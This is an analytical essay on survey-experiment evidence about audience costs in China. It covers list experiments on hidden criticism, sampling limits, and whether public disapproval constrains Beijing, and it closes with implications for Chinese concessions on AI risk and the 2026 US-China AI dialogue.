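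Reassurance may be especially difficult between Beijing and Washington. The security dilemma is the tendency of states to see each other's defensive measures as threats. Quek and Mark Bell ran parallel experiments on it in China and the United States in early 2020 and mid-2023, summarised on the University of Hong Kong page. They reminded respondents of potentially calming facts, including economic interdependence and the reciprocity of the dilemma, but this did little to reduce perceptions of threat. Respondents that suspicious might well discount an American promise not to exploit a Chinese retreat. However, a reminder in a survey is weaker than a foreign government's public commitment, so the experiments give reason to doubt that such a promise would work but do not show that it would fail.

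### Two audiences for the same explanation

When a government explains its retreat to its own citizens, its rivals hear the explanation too. In the Japanese "mirror experiment" by Kohama, Quek and Tago, the strategies that helped a leader at home generally did little for his reputation abroad. The respondents were Japanese, so reputation abroad was presumably measured by how they judged a Chinese leader who backed down.

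If so, the Japanese public may accept that its own leader retreated for good reasons, but see only a retreat when the other side gives the same reasons. Quek and Yeung found a similar double standard with tariffs.

The double standard limits how useful it is to present a concession as a win, because doing so may convince people in Chengdu that China has won without convincing anybody in Tokyo or Washington. The exchange of tariffs has less of this problem, since foreigners can see that both sides gave something.

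In a later Japanese experiment, public approval of a leader who backed down depended on what the leader could offer in place of resistance. For *To War or Not to War*, Viet Hung Nguyen Cao told 1,905 Japanese respondents in December 2021 that China had occupied one of the disputed islands and that their government had taken a tough stance and then backed down. Approval rose by 15 points when the government cited the threat of war and by 17 when it cited the heavy casualties of retaking the island. The most effective responses were asking the United Nations to mediate and taking China to an international court, both of which gave the public some action against China in place of a fight. Citing the threat of Chinese economic sanctions did not significantly help. Japanese voters differ from the Chinese public and have a strong tradition of pacifism, but the result is a reason not to assume that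 economic reasons that suit a tariff cut would also excuse the loss of an island.

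## How far can the answers given in Chinese surveys be trusted?

Chinese survey answers are more reliable for comparing randomly assigned groups than for measuring how popular the government is. People who hide their criticism lower the measured disapproval in every group, but much of that error cancels out when researchers compare groups, unless one version of the story makes criticism feel riskier than another. Most of the evidence on territorial threats comes from well-educated internet users surveyed between 2014 and early 2016, usually about a hypothetical crisis.

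### How a list experiment uncovers hidden criticism

Preference falsification means giving a politically safe answer instead of one's real opinion. Researchers can't detect it in any single answer, so they use list experiments, which let people express an opinion without stating it directly. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users between April and June 2018. They asked one group how many of four kinds of people they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Another group saw the same list plus the central government. Respondents gave only a number, so someone who answered "three" did not reveal which three they trusted.

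Suppose the first group trusts 2.10 items on average and the second 2.85 (both figures are invented). Because the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.75 must come from the added item, so about 75 percent of people trust the central government. If 90 percent say they trust it when asked directly, about 15 percent of people are claiming trust they don't have.

The list experiment doesn't conceal the answers of people at the extremes. Someone who trusts nobody on the longer list has to answer "zero", which reveals distrust of the government. Nicholson and Huang found no evidence of this problem in their data. Respondents who think the authorities are reading may still give a safe number, and the list experiment then also understates criticism.

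The table gives their results and those they cite from Wenfang Tang's nationally representative face-to-face survey. The last column is the gap divided by the share who doubted the government according to the list.

| Question | Yes to a direct question (%) | Yes by the list (%) | Gap (points) | Doubters who hid their view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the central government (Tang, 2012–13) | 92 | 88 | 4 | 33 |
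| Trust the central government (2018) | 90.4 | 76.7 | 13.7 | 59 |
| Trust local government (2018) | 72.3 | 67 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Support removing the presidential term limit (2018) | 59.6 | 37 | 22.6 | 36 |

Concealment depends heavily on the question. The term-limit survey took place weeks after the change that allowed Xi Jinping to stay on as president, and many people who openly supported the change apparently did not mean it. (The table leaves out those who gave a neutral answer. Most of them seem to have been opponents too, since the list put their support at 44 percent.)

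Other online studies found more concealment. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments on standard measures of regime support and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang cite a gap of 25 points from the published version of that study and 28 points from another online survey. They suggest several reasons for Tang's much smaller gap, including the difference between online and face-to-face surveys and a real increase in sensitivity after 2013. They also suspect that unweighted samples account for part of the larger gaps.

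List experiments are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the estimate that 67 percent trust local government extends below 50 percent, so the margin of error is at least 17 points. The 5-point gap for local government could therefore easily be noise, and the percentages in the last column are rough.

Some researchers think the problem is smaller than these gaps suggest. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites recent evidence that preference falsification may be more limited than commonly assumed, and that direct questions sometimes work better than list experiments. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) measured how often people fail to answer questions about their regime, and found that people in many authoritarian countries did so no more often than people in democracies. This suggests that the questions are not very sensitive there. But self-censorship was higher in regimes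 without electoral competition for the executive, a group that includes China. Counting missing answers also overlooks people who answer but lie.

A Chinese survey experiment that Mark Bell and Kai Quek published in 2018 provides better evidence of candour. According to HKU's summary, Chinese respondents were as reluctant to use force against democracies as Western respondents are. Faking this reluctance would not obviously please the Communist Party, so these respondents were probably giving their own reactions.

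### What hidden criticism does to an audience cost

Suppose the same share of critics hide their opinion whether the government stays out or breaks a threat. Then:

measured audience cost = true audience cost × (1 − share of critics who hide)

If the same share of respondents hide their views in both groups, the measured cost is too small but has the right sign. If the share differs between the groups, the measured cost can be wrong in either direction. The first row of the table gives Li and Chen's figures for the invasion scenario. In the other rows, the shares who hide their views are invented.

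| Critics who hide | True disapproval, stayed out (%) | True disapproval, empty threat (%) | True audience cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 45 | 12 |
| A quarter in both groups | 44 | 60 | 16 |
| A tenth after staying out, a quarter after an empty threat | 37 | 60 | 23 |
| A quarter after staying out, a tenth after an empty threat | 44 | 50 | 6 |

Random assignment can't make criticism feel equally safe in both groups, because the story each group reads affects how safe it feels. Staying out of a foreign war is consistent with Beijing's official line on non-intervention, so criticising it means contradicting government doctrine. Complaining about an empty threat may feel safer, because the respondent is asking the government to keep its word. But an empty threat is also more embarrassing for leaders, so people may be more careful about criticising it.

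The survey answers limit how much disapproval people can have hidden. After an empty threat, 45 percent of respondents said they disapproved. If 59 percent of critics had kept quiet, as the 2018 list experiment implies for distrust of the central government, true disapproval would be 45 ÷ 0.41, or about 110 percent, which is impossible. At most 55 percent of the critics can have hidden their view, and the share was probably far lower, because almost every policy has some supporters. Judging a made-up decision about Country B seems to be less sensitive than judging the central government.

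Li and Chen give a different reason for confidence, arguing that Chinese citizens are generally free to express their views to researchers. They cite a study of the Chinese internet which found that censors tolerated even explicit criticism of leaders, but not posts that might set off collective action. That study was published in 2013 and was about what censors allowed, which may differ from what a cautious person dares to tell a survey firm.

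Concealment may also distort comparisons between groups. Robinson and Tannenberg found that self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust, while those with low incomes did not. This could partly explain why Li and Chen measured smaller audience costs among women and the young. It is unlikely to explain all of the age gap, because for the true cost to be the same at all ages, about 65 percent of young critics would have had to hide their views even if no older critics did.

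*Reputational Self-Censorship* uses its title term for hiding one's real views to avoid social pressure from fellow citizens, as opposed to punishment by the state. In a dispute with Japan, that pressure could inflate the measured audience cost, because someone who is relieved that the government backed down may say he disapproves to avoid seeming unpatriotic. An anonymous questionnaire should weaken this pressure without removing it. Nicholson and Huang found that, even online, people who habitually adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did.

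In the experiments on justifications, an appeal to China's peaceful identity sounds like something the government would say, so a wary respondent may infer from it which answer is expected. Approval could then rise even if the appeal persuades nobody. When respondents hide their real views, the measured audience cost is probably too small, but the measured benefit of an official-sounding justification may be too large.

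Researchers could check this by putting a list experiment inside an audience-cost experiment. Half of the people who read each story would see a list of government decisions that includes the one from the story, and the other half would see the list without it. This would require a large sample. If answers to the lists vary by about 0.9 items from person to person, even a margin of error of 12 points, as large as the effect, would require about 900 people in each of the four groups. That is more people than took part in Li and Chen's two 2014 surveys combined.

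### Who answers online surveys

Li and Chen's respondents had all chosen to join a survey panel, and most had degrees. Li and Chen argue that such samples are much closer to China's internet users, then about half of the population, and that the government presumably cares more about internet users' opinions than other citizens'.

An unrepresentative sample distorts the results of an experiment less than those of an opinion poll. If a broken threat raised disapproval by 12 points among graduates, farmers and pensioners alike, a survey of graduates alone would estimate the audience cost correctly, even if graduates were more critical in general. The estimate is biased only when the size of the effect differs between groups that the sample over- or under-represents.

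Reweighting can correct some of those proportions by counting the answers of under-represented people more heavily and those of over-represented people less. In Li and Chen's combined 2014 sample, about 46 percent of respondents were under 30. With all four kinds of retreat pooled, the audience cost was 4.9 points for them, 14 for older people and about 10 overall. If only a fifth of Chinese adults were under 30 (an assumption for illustration), the reweighted cost would be 0.2 × 4.9 + 0.8 × 14, or about 12 points. This correction is fairly safe because the sample included plenty of older people.

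The same calculation doesn't work for education. The measured loss was 3.8 points among people without degrees and 10 among graduates, so if 85 percent of adults have no degree, the reweighted loss would be a little under 5 points. But the stay-out group had so few people without a degree that each would have to be counted many times over. The margin of error would be about 12 points either way, too wide for the estimate to be useful.

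Reweighting also can't correct for traits that researchers did not measure. A person without a degree who joins a survey panel may differ from one who would never join, and people who are not online do not appear in the sample. Nicholson and Huang weighted their sample to match adult internet users, so their results do not describe the whole country. They weighted on sex, Party membership, whether people were over 30 and whether they had a degree, so the weights do not distinguish a 31-year-old from a 75-year-old. Quek and Yeung matched their trade-war sample to the national population, but not on education.

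Some people in online panels also click through without reading, which, like uniform concealment, makes effects look smaller than they are. If a fifth of respondents ignored the story, a true effect of 15 points would appear as 12. Weiss and Dafoe analysed attentiveness in the supplement to *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*.

### What a vignette leaves out

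Every respondent who reads a vignette learns that the government made a threat and then retreated. In a real dispute, state media may barely mention the retreat, and censors may remove posts about it. A vignette therefore measures disapproval among people who know about the retreat. If only half of the public learned of it, and the other half reacted as though the government had stayed out of the dispute, Li and Chen's 12-point effect would shrink to 6 points.

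Many people might not look for uncensored news even if they could reach it. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information, but after temporary encouragement they kept seeking it out, and what they read had broad and substantial effects on them. A quiet concession could therefore go unnoticed by most people, while a dramatic crisis might prompt them to look for news, as the researchers' encouragement did.

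Rumour, unlike censorship, can exaggerate how much the government gave up. Respondents in an experiment are given the terms as established fact and hear no claims that the real deal was worse.

Real disputes also come with official propaganda. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* identifies pacifying the public as one possible motive for a campaign, and a campaign with that aim should affect disapproval very differently from one meant to mobilise the public. A concession without any justification is therefore a useful baseline but unlikely in practice.

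Respondents also answer within minutes of reading about the crisis, so a single survey can't show whether anger at a retreat would last a week or a year. That matters because a government can wait for anger to fade.

Setting a vignette in a real dispute solves part of the problem. *Can China Back Down?* used an invented crisis with Japan, so respondents drew on their actual feelings about that country, which they could not have done with an unnamed "Country A".

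Respondents who read about real countries may have been more guarded, like the people whom Weiss and Dafoe reminded of recent events. Real countries also make the cause of an effect harder to identify. Respondents who read about Japan, for example, may assume details that the researchers never mentioned, such as American involvement, and different people will assume different things.

The best reply to these objections is that studies with different designs produced the same main result. Chinese respondents disapproved of a broken threat to an unnamed invader, a broken promise to the United Nations, and inaction after an explicit threat in China's own territorial disputes. The artificial features of such different stories are unlikely to have produced this result each time. But the findings match only in the direction of the effect. None of these studies observed the Chinese public before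 and after Beijing actually broke a public threat, so the size of the loss in a real crisis remains a guess.

### Answers from before the trade war and the pandemic

China has been through a trade war and a pandemic since the main experiments on territorial threats. Most later experiments on Chinese samples have dealt with tariffs and measured reactions to concessions instead of broken military threats. Han and Fu have returned to territorial threats, but their 2025 abstract gives no results. The main estimates of how much public support a leader loses over an empty threat still come from the older experiments.

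Bell and Quek (2025) provide some evidence on how quickly such attitudes change. They repeated their security-dilemma experiments after three years, partly to see whether this way of thinking changed with the political context. Calming reminders did little, even reminders that both countries have nuclear weapons or that people can sometimes tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Bell and Quek conclude that their findings fit the view that the security dilemma is relatively intractable, which would be hard to defend if the suspicion had faded between the two surveys. This makes it more likely that basic attitudes towards the rival country have also lasted since 2015. It is weaker evidence about audience costs, because people can remain as suspicious of the United States and still judge their own leader's retreat differently.

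Yue's results suggest the opposite, since the weight people gave to economic losses changed within five months. The two findings are compatible if suspicion of a rival is a settled attitude, while the economic losses people will accept to stand firm depend on recent experience. In that case, the finding that the public dislikes a broken threat is probably more durable than the exact 12-point figure.

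Recent polls show a public that distrusts Washington but does not want a break with it. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports that only 17 percent of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend in a survey between April and June 2025, yet a majority wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment. *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) found similarly unfavourable views of the United States, although most respondents thought that peaceful and friendly relations mattered for China's economic development. When asked about particular countries in Asia, respondents also supported military coercion in several cases. Neither poll tested reactions to a retreat, but the results suggest that the argument that conflict would harm development probably still appeals to some of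 the public, and that a retreat under American pressure is probably no easier to defend than it was in 2015.

Willingness to criticise may have changed along with opinion. If Nicholson and Huang are right that questions about the central government became more sensitive after 2013, Li and Chen's respondents may have answered more openly than people would now. Surveillance is a possible reason. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) found in an experiment in Kazakhstan that people who believe they are under surveillance express political views less. If a new survey found a smaller audience cost in China, it could mean that the public had become more forgiving or only more careful. Researchers would need to run a list experiment alongside the survey to tell which.

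## Does public disapproval constrain Chinese leaders?

Public disapproval probably gives Chinese leaders a reason to avoid backing down publicly, but no survey has shown it changing a decision in Beijing. For disapproval to affect decisions, dissatisfied citizens would have to do something that leaders notice and worry about, and the state would have to be unable to calm them easily beforehand. For it to make Chinese threats more credible, as Fearon's theory predicts, foreign governments would also have to believe that it constrains leaders.

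### What dissatisfied citizens say they would do

In the May 2015 survey, Li and Chen asked everyone what they would do if they were dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy. Respondents wrote their own answers, and Li and Chen sorted the 2,063 replies into six groups.

| Answer (percent) | Everyone (2,063) | Disapproved of the government in the scenario (427) | Party members with degrees (498) | Graduates outside the Party (1,075) | Neither graduates nor Party members (423) |
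|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 36 | 33 | 41 | 45 |
| No complaint to make | 15 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Discuss it with friends | 14 | 17 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Complain on social media | 17 | 23 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| Complain to the government | 11 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Protest | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Many of those who would do nothing thought that ordinary people's opinions did not matter. One would "take a shower and go to bed". People who would complain to the government mentioned the Foreign Ministry's online message board, telephone hotlines and deputies to the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

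Li and Chen count discussing the matter with friends as a way of expressing disapproval, which brings the share who would act to 45 percent. But private conversations do not reach the leadership. Without them, 31 percent of all respondents would do something officials could see, as would about 41 percent of those who had just disapproved of the government's conduct in the peacekeeping scenario.

The 2015 survey is a better guide than the February 2014 survey to what people do when they disapprove, because it asked them to supply their own answers. Only 23 percent of those who disapproved mentioned social media. The 2014 survey had suggested a more active public. Of the people who disapproved of the government's handling of the invasion, 52 percent said they would forward relevant posts online, 23 percent would post comments of their own, and only 24 percent would do nothing. But the only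 actions on that survey's short list of answers were forwarding posts and writing them, and it is easier to choose an action from a list than to think of one.

Even these are only intentions, and intentions to protest are especially hard to interpret. Two percent of China's adults would be around 20 million people, whereas the anti-Japanese demonstrations of 2012, which the authorities tolerated for a time, drew tens of thousands. The only "protest" answer Li and Chen print is also ambiguous, because the Chinese phrase (*tichu kangyi*) means to lodge a protest, which someone could do by letter. But people who would take to the streets have good reason not to tell a marketing firm, so the true share could be higher or lower than 2 percent.

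Li and Chen think online complaints matter because they can turn into protests. Complaints show people how many others agree and give them a place to organise. An autocrat overthrown by protesters may also lose more than his office, so Li and Chen suggest that Beijing may be more vulnerable to online opinion than elected governments are to approval ratings. Their argument is weakest at the step from complaining to organising. If censors tolerate criticism but block calls to act together, as the study Li and Chen cite found, angry people have trouble finding each other even though officials learn of their anger. Weeks's first condition for audience costs in an autocracy was that some group could act together against the leader, and ordinary citizens can do that only when the censors and the police fail to stop them.

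### Graduates, Party members and the people who choose leaders

The selectorate, the people with a say in who leads, is the group that can most obviously act against a Chinese leader. In China it consists of the Party's Central Committee, its revolutionary elders and the top military commanders. Susan Shirk, an American specialist on Chinese politics, put it at fewer than 500 people in 1993. Researchers cannot survey them, so Li and Chen used the respondents they thought most similar, Party members with degrees. Half of this group said they would act on their dissatisfaction, compared with 45 percent of graduates outside the Party and 40 percent of people with neither a degree nor Party membership. Li and Chen take this as tentative evidence that audience costs matter in China.

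The gap between graduates inside and outside the Party is small enough to be due to chance. But 16 percent of Party graduates would complain to the government, compared with 10 percent of other graduates, probably because Party members know whom to write to.

Two of the paper's other claims about Party members overstate its figures. It says that most of the Party graduates who would act chose official channels, but 82 of the 249 did, slightly fewer than the 88 who chose social media. It also says that most Party members without degrees chose protest. Only 10 of 67 did, a much higher share than in other groups but still a handful of people.

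More fundamentally, a Party member with a degree and an account on a survey panel may resemble a member of the Central Committee in schooling, but the Central Committee member does not need a complaint hotline and has career and factional reasons for supporting or abandoning a leader. Being willing to speak up is also different from disapproving, and Party members in the 2014 surveys seemed, if anything, to disapprove of empty threats less than other people did.

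Public anger might still influence the selectorate indirectly. A rival within the leadership could use an unpopular retreat against the person who ordered it, even if most of the public did nothing. In that case the 40 percent would matter much less than what the elite believed about public opinion. Li and Chen's survey was not designed to test this.

### Calming the public before a retreat

Public opinion need not constrain a government that can change it. The Party has openly claimed this ability since 2008, when then-leader Hu Jintao introduced the idea of "public opinion channelling", a term from flood control. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Chubb's report on his 2022 survey, compares the system to a dam with hundreds of sluice gates. Officials open the gates with a strongly worded statement, a few outspoken military commentators or slightly looser instructions to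 the censors, directing public anger towards the dispute they choose.

Beijing has both encouraged and limited publicity about its border disputes with India. In 2017 Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project near the Siliguri Corridor, the narrow strip of land that connects India with its north-east. During the 72-day standoff, Beijing issued more than 20 official statements, and state media warned that the public's patience was running out. When soldiers died in fighting on the same border in 2020, Beijing tried to keep the public from learning much about it. The 2020 fighting was far bloodier, so it should have received more publicity than the 2017 standoff if spontaneous public anger had determined the amount.

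A government may publicize a dispute without wanting a fight. Frances Yaping Wang, a political scientist who studies Chinese media campaigns, argues that some of them are meant to calm the public and make room for moderation. People who are already angry are unlikely to trust a government that ignores the insult. A government that condemns it loudly shows that it shares their anger, and can then tell them that it is handling the matter and no further action is necessary.

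Chubb and Wang (2023) examined the campaign over the 2016 South China Sea arbitration in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, which weighs pacification against other motives. Beijing might have been mobilising supporters, threatening foreign governments or diverting attention from trouble at home. The events of that summer fit some of these better than others:

- **Pacification** fits the combination of furious language with very little action. Officials called the ruling worthless, while censors curbed online calls for war and police guarded the Philippine embassy.
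- **Threatening foreign governments** fits the promise to meet any provocation with whatever measures were necessary. It fits the censorship less well, because a government that wants to look as though it is under pressure from its public has little reason to hide the most warlike part of it.
- **Mobilising supporters** fits the length of the campaign, which ran through 2015 and 2016, well before there was a ruling to be angry about. Beijing wanted to discredit the tribunal, and that required officials, scholars and journalists to repeat the same arguments.
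- **Diversion** is the hardest to support from the timing, since the tribunal and not Beijing chose the date of the ruling.

A single editorial can serve several of these motives. Beijing does not publish its deliberations, so Chubb doubts that anyone will settle such arguments decisively.

The strongest objection to pacification is that the 2016 campaign may have created the anger it was supposed to calm. In 2013 more than 60 percent of Chinese respondents had supported taking the disputes to arbitration. If state media had said little about the ruling, many people might not have noticed that China had lost. The best reply is that the ruling was world news, so Beijing could not count on keeping it quiet. But this shows only that Beijing needed some campaign, not such a large one.

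If Wang is right, the Chinese government evidently thinks public opinion matters, because it works to calm the public. But if calming the public is easy, opinion does not limit the government much. In the earlier example, a leader who would lose 10 by fighting backed down once his rival had reduced his loss from conceding to 9. If a media campaign at home reduced that loss to 9 instead, he would also back down, as long as he lost less than 1 by running the campaign. Experiments on official persuasion suggest that such campaigns can have some effect, but nobody measured Chinese opinion before and after the 2016 campaign to see whether it calmed anyone.

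If a government can calm its public at will, foreigners have no reason to believe that it can't back down.

### Do foreigners believe that Beijing can't back down?

Chinese diplomats routinely hint that public opinion limits the concessions they can make. They have reason to say so whether or not it is true, because it gives them an excuse to refuse and may get them a better offer. Chubb's two surveys show how people outside China interpret Chinese public anger during a crisis.

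The 2022 survey covered citizens of Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Respondents imagined an accidental clash between their own country and China, at sea in most versions and on the land border for Indians and Kazakhs. People on both sides had died, and Chinese forces were demanding to arrest the local commander. Both governments were keeping the standoff secret, and Chinese officials were privately threatening economic punishment and, if necessary, force. Respondents estimated, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely China was to use force, to impose economic punishment and to back down.

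Respondents then read that Beijing had made the crisis public, through a threatening official statement, a wave of online warmongering or mass street protests, and estimated China's resolve again. This time, 43 percent raised their estimate and 39 percent lowered it. The report covers 10,852 responses.

This is close to an even split, and some of the movement is probably noise, because people asked twice for a number between 0 and 100 often give different answers. A group that answered twice without reading any news would have shown how much was noise. The differences between kinds of resolve are more informative. More people lowered than raised their estimate of China's willingness to use force. But publicity generally made people think economic punishment was more likely and a Chinese retreat less likely, so they expected a long and expensive standoff more than a war.

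Interpretations also varied with the source of the anger and the respondent's country. Many respondents thought the official statement was a bluff about using force. Online warmongering was a more convincing sign of military resolve, except in Vietnam, where it sharply lowered people's estimates of that resolve. The report suggests this is because the Vietnamese also live under a Leninist party and know how easily one can manipulate online opinion. Street protests persuaded people that China would not back down, but they were the weakest signal that it would escalate. Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seemed to see them as a safety valve that made war less likely. Only Singaporeans consistently took Chinese public anger as a sign of resolve.

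*Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey but analysed only the estimates people gave while the crisis was still secret. Across 13,051 responses, people already thought China fairly resolved before they knew anything about its public. On average they put the chance of force at 64 percent, of economic punishment at 64 percent and of a Chinese retreat at 47 percent. Estimates of China's resolve were higher among people who thought it powerful and among people who disliked it. Those with cold feelings towards China, the group least inclined to accommodate it, gave a 41 percent chance that it would back down, compared with 55 percent among those with warm feelings. It is unclear from the data whether dislike leads people to see resolve or the reverse.

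Experts take Chinese public opinion more seriously than ordinary citizens do. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) reports a similar before-and-after survey, run in late 2023 and early 2024, of 799 international affairs experts in nine places, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Taiwan and India. After Beijing went public, the experts substantially raised their estimates that China would use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. While the crisis was secret, American experts were the most confident that China would back down, but they and the British and Australian experts raised their estimates more than experts in the other six places did.

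The experts are the better sample for judging whether foreign governments believe that public disapproval constrains Chinese leaders, since governments hear from analysts and former officials more often than from a cross-section of the public. But an expert who raises her estimate of Chinese resolve may not think the public constrains Beijing. She may instead think Beijing had already decided to escalate and was preparing its people for it. Chubb's questions can't distinguish between these beliefs because they measure how resolved China looks, and either belief would raise that estimate.

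Believing in China's resolve did not make people more willing to give way. In the citizen survey, 60 to 65 percent kept the same policy preferences after the news. Nearly 20 percent became more favourable to sending military reinforcements and 17 percent became less favourable, a small net move towards confrontation. Among the experts, the main effect was also greater approval of a military response and of standing firm against economic punishment. In Fearon's theory, a rival who sees that a leader can't retreat has a reason to retreat first. These respondents saw more resolve but leaned towards confrontation, perhaps because a public threat makes conceding more humiliating for them as well.

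In real crises, foreign governments have sometimes softened their position after displays of public anger in China, and sometimes not. During the Scarborough Shoal standoff of 2012, a wave of online warmongering in China preceded Manila's return to negotiations, and Beijing gained control of the shoal. The Philippines later brought the case against China that led to the contentious tribunal ruling of 2016. Anti-Japanese protests in August 2012 did not stop Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda from nationalising the disputed islands. After larger protests in September, Japan did not confront the Chinese patrol ships that entered the surrounding waters, but it might have avoided a clash even without the protests.

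### Do leaders make threats they could be punished for dropping?

Some scholars doubt that audience costs matter much to any government, let alone an unelected one. In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found very little sign of them. They argue that leaders think it unwise to make threats too clear to back out of, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. In a 2012 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

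China's reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 illustrates how a government can sound threatening without committing itself. Chinese officials had warned for months of dire consequences if Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, went, but it was the editor of a state-run tabloid who raised the possibility of shooting down her plane. The plane landed safely. After she left, the Chinese military fired ballistic missiles into the sea around the island and simulated a blockade. Chubb and colleagues note that some foreign observers took this as proof of resolve and others as proof that Beijing would not follow through. A Chinese citizen could also draw either conclusion, and could not easily accuse the government of breaking its word.

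The usual reply to the historical argument is that the selection problem would make clear threats and visible punishments rare even if audience costs were large. This is a good defence of the claim that audience costs exist, but it gives little support to the claim that they decide crises, because a punishment that leaders can nearly always avoid by speaking vaguely seldom commits them to a course of action. It would still be a modest constraint, since it would lead governments to prefer vague language.

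Li and Chen mention Snyder, Borghard and Trachtenberg among the critics who see no direct evidence of audience costs in practice, and present experiments as the response. The experiments answer part of the criticism. In the peacekeeping survey, Chinese respondents punished the broken promise itself, which is hard to reconcile with a public that judges only the substance of policy. But the critics also argue that leaders seldom make plain threats, and the experiments don't address this because every respondent in the broken-threat versions read about one. Weiss and Dafoe's finding that the Chinese public approves of bluster suggests why a leader would prefer to be vague.

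Snyder and Borghard wrote about leaders whom voters can remove. Chinese leaders cannot be voted out, so the doubts apply to them at least as strongly, unless fear of unrest constrains them as much as elections would.

### What citizens can't tell researchers about the leadership

Li and Chen concede that they do not know how leaders perceive public disapproval or how they would react to it. A larger or better sample of citizens would not answer this, because the experiments measure how citizens react, and researchers cannot randomise what the Politburo reads about public opinion and then observe its decisions. In some countries researchers can put scenarios to decision-makers, and one team did so with a sample of Israeli elites to find out which signals they thought credible. No comparable study of China's top leaders exists.

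A constrained government and an unconstrained one can look the same from outside. Chinese leaders may refuse to compromise over the Diaoyu Islands because they fear the public, or simply because they want the islands. They may compromise quietly because they fear the public enough to hide the deal, or because they see no need to inform the public. The 12-point rise in disapproval after an empty threat is compatible with all four explanations.

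Better evidence would have to come from inside the Party-state, such as internal reports on public opinion and draft decisions that officials changed after reading those reports. Chubb proposes that foreign researchers and analysts respond to claims of public pressure by asking which concessions Xi Jinping has wanted to make but felt unable to, how anyone knows he wanted to, and why the Propaganda Department doesn't change public opinion if it prevents a useful compromise. A Chinese official may not be able to answer candidly, but one convincing example of a compromise that Xi wanted but abandoned for fear of the public would be stronger evidence of a constraint than another survey of citizens.

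## What do the results imply for presenting Chinese concessions on AI risk?

The results suggest that Beijing could most easily defend a concession on AI risk if Washington took the same step, and would find it hardest after an American ultimatum. A concession here means a limit, disclosure, inspection or other obligation on AI that Beijing accepts in dealings with Washington or other governments. No survey experiment seems to have asked Chinese respondents about such a concession, so the conclusions in this section are inferred from experiments on disputes over islands, tariffs and peacekeeping. The closest experiment, in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China.

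Ordinary surveys offer a little evidence. Corvino and Li (2024), in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 61 percent thought that making it safe required cooperation between China and the United States. The paper also cites a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, in which 27.4 percent supported pausing the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Almost 91 percent wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for large models used in social services. Support for the framework is probably inflated, since few people object to one in the abstract, but the gap suggests that the content of a concession may matter more than the explanation given for it.

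### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A classic audience cost requires a threat, and Beijing has usually made no threat on AI that it would have to abandon. Without one, *a* in the earlier algebra is zero and Li and Chen's 12 points do not apply. The leader still loses *c*, which reflects the public's objection to the concession itself.

Beijing could lose public support that it would not otherwise lose if it publicly ruled out a concession and then made it. If it announced that foreign inspectors would never enter a Chinese AI laboratory and later admitted them, the public could see that it had gone back on its word. A government that expects to make concessions therefore has good reason not to rule them out in public.

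Two other costs are more likely. One is appearing to yield to American pressure. American military pressure made respondents harsher on a leader who backed down over the Diaoyu Islands, but American pressure over AI is mostly economic, so the currency study by Gueorguiev and colleagues is the closer parallel. American officials have threatened to punish Chinese AI companies for "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) replied that Washington was "stigmatizing Chinese companies" and imposing sanctions on "fabricated grounds". If Beijing tightened its own rules on distillation, even for good reasons, it would have to explain why it was doing what Washington had demanded.

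Chinese leaders would probably also lose public approval if they promised to cooperate and then failed to. In the peacekeeping experiment, disapproval rose by about 9 points when China broke its promise to the United Nations. The AI equivalent might be promising to warn Washington of dangerous incidents and then concealing one. But respondents in the experiment knew about the broken promise, whereas the public might never hear of a concealed incident.

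Unlike backing down over a disputed island, a concession on AI gives up no territory, and few citizens have grown up with slogans about model testing. It may therefore provoke less anger, leaving less for a justification to reduce. However, keeping the peace over an island protects the economy, while restraint on AI may slow a technology that most of the students welcomed.

### What Beijing agreed to in 2026

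During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together. The first talks took place in September, as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them.

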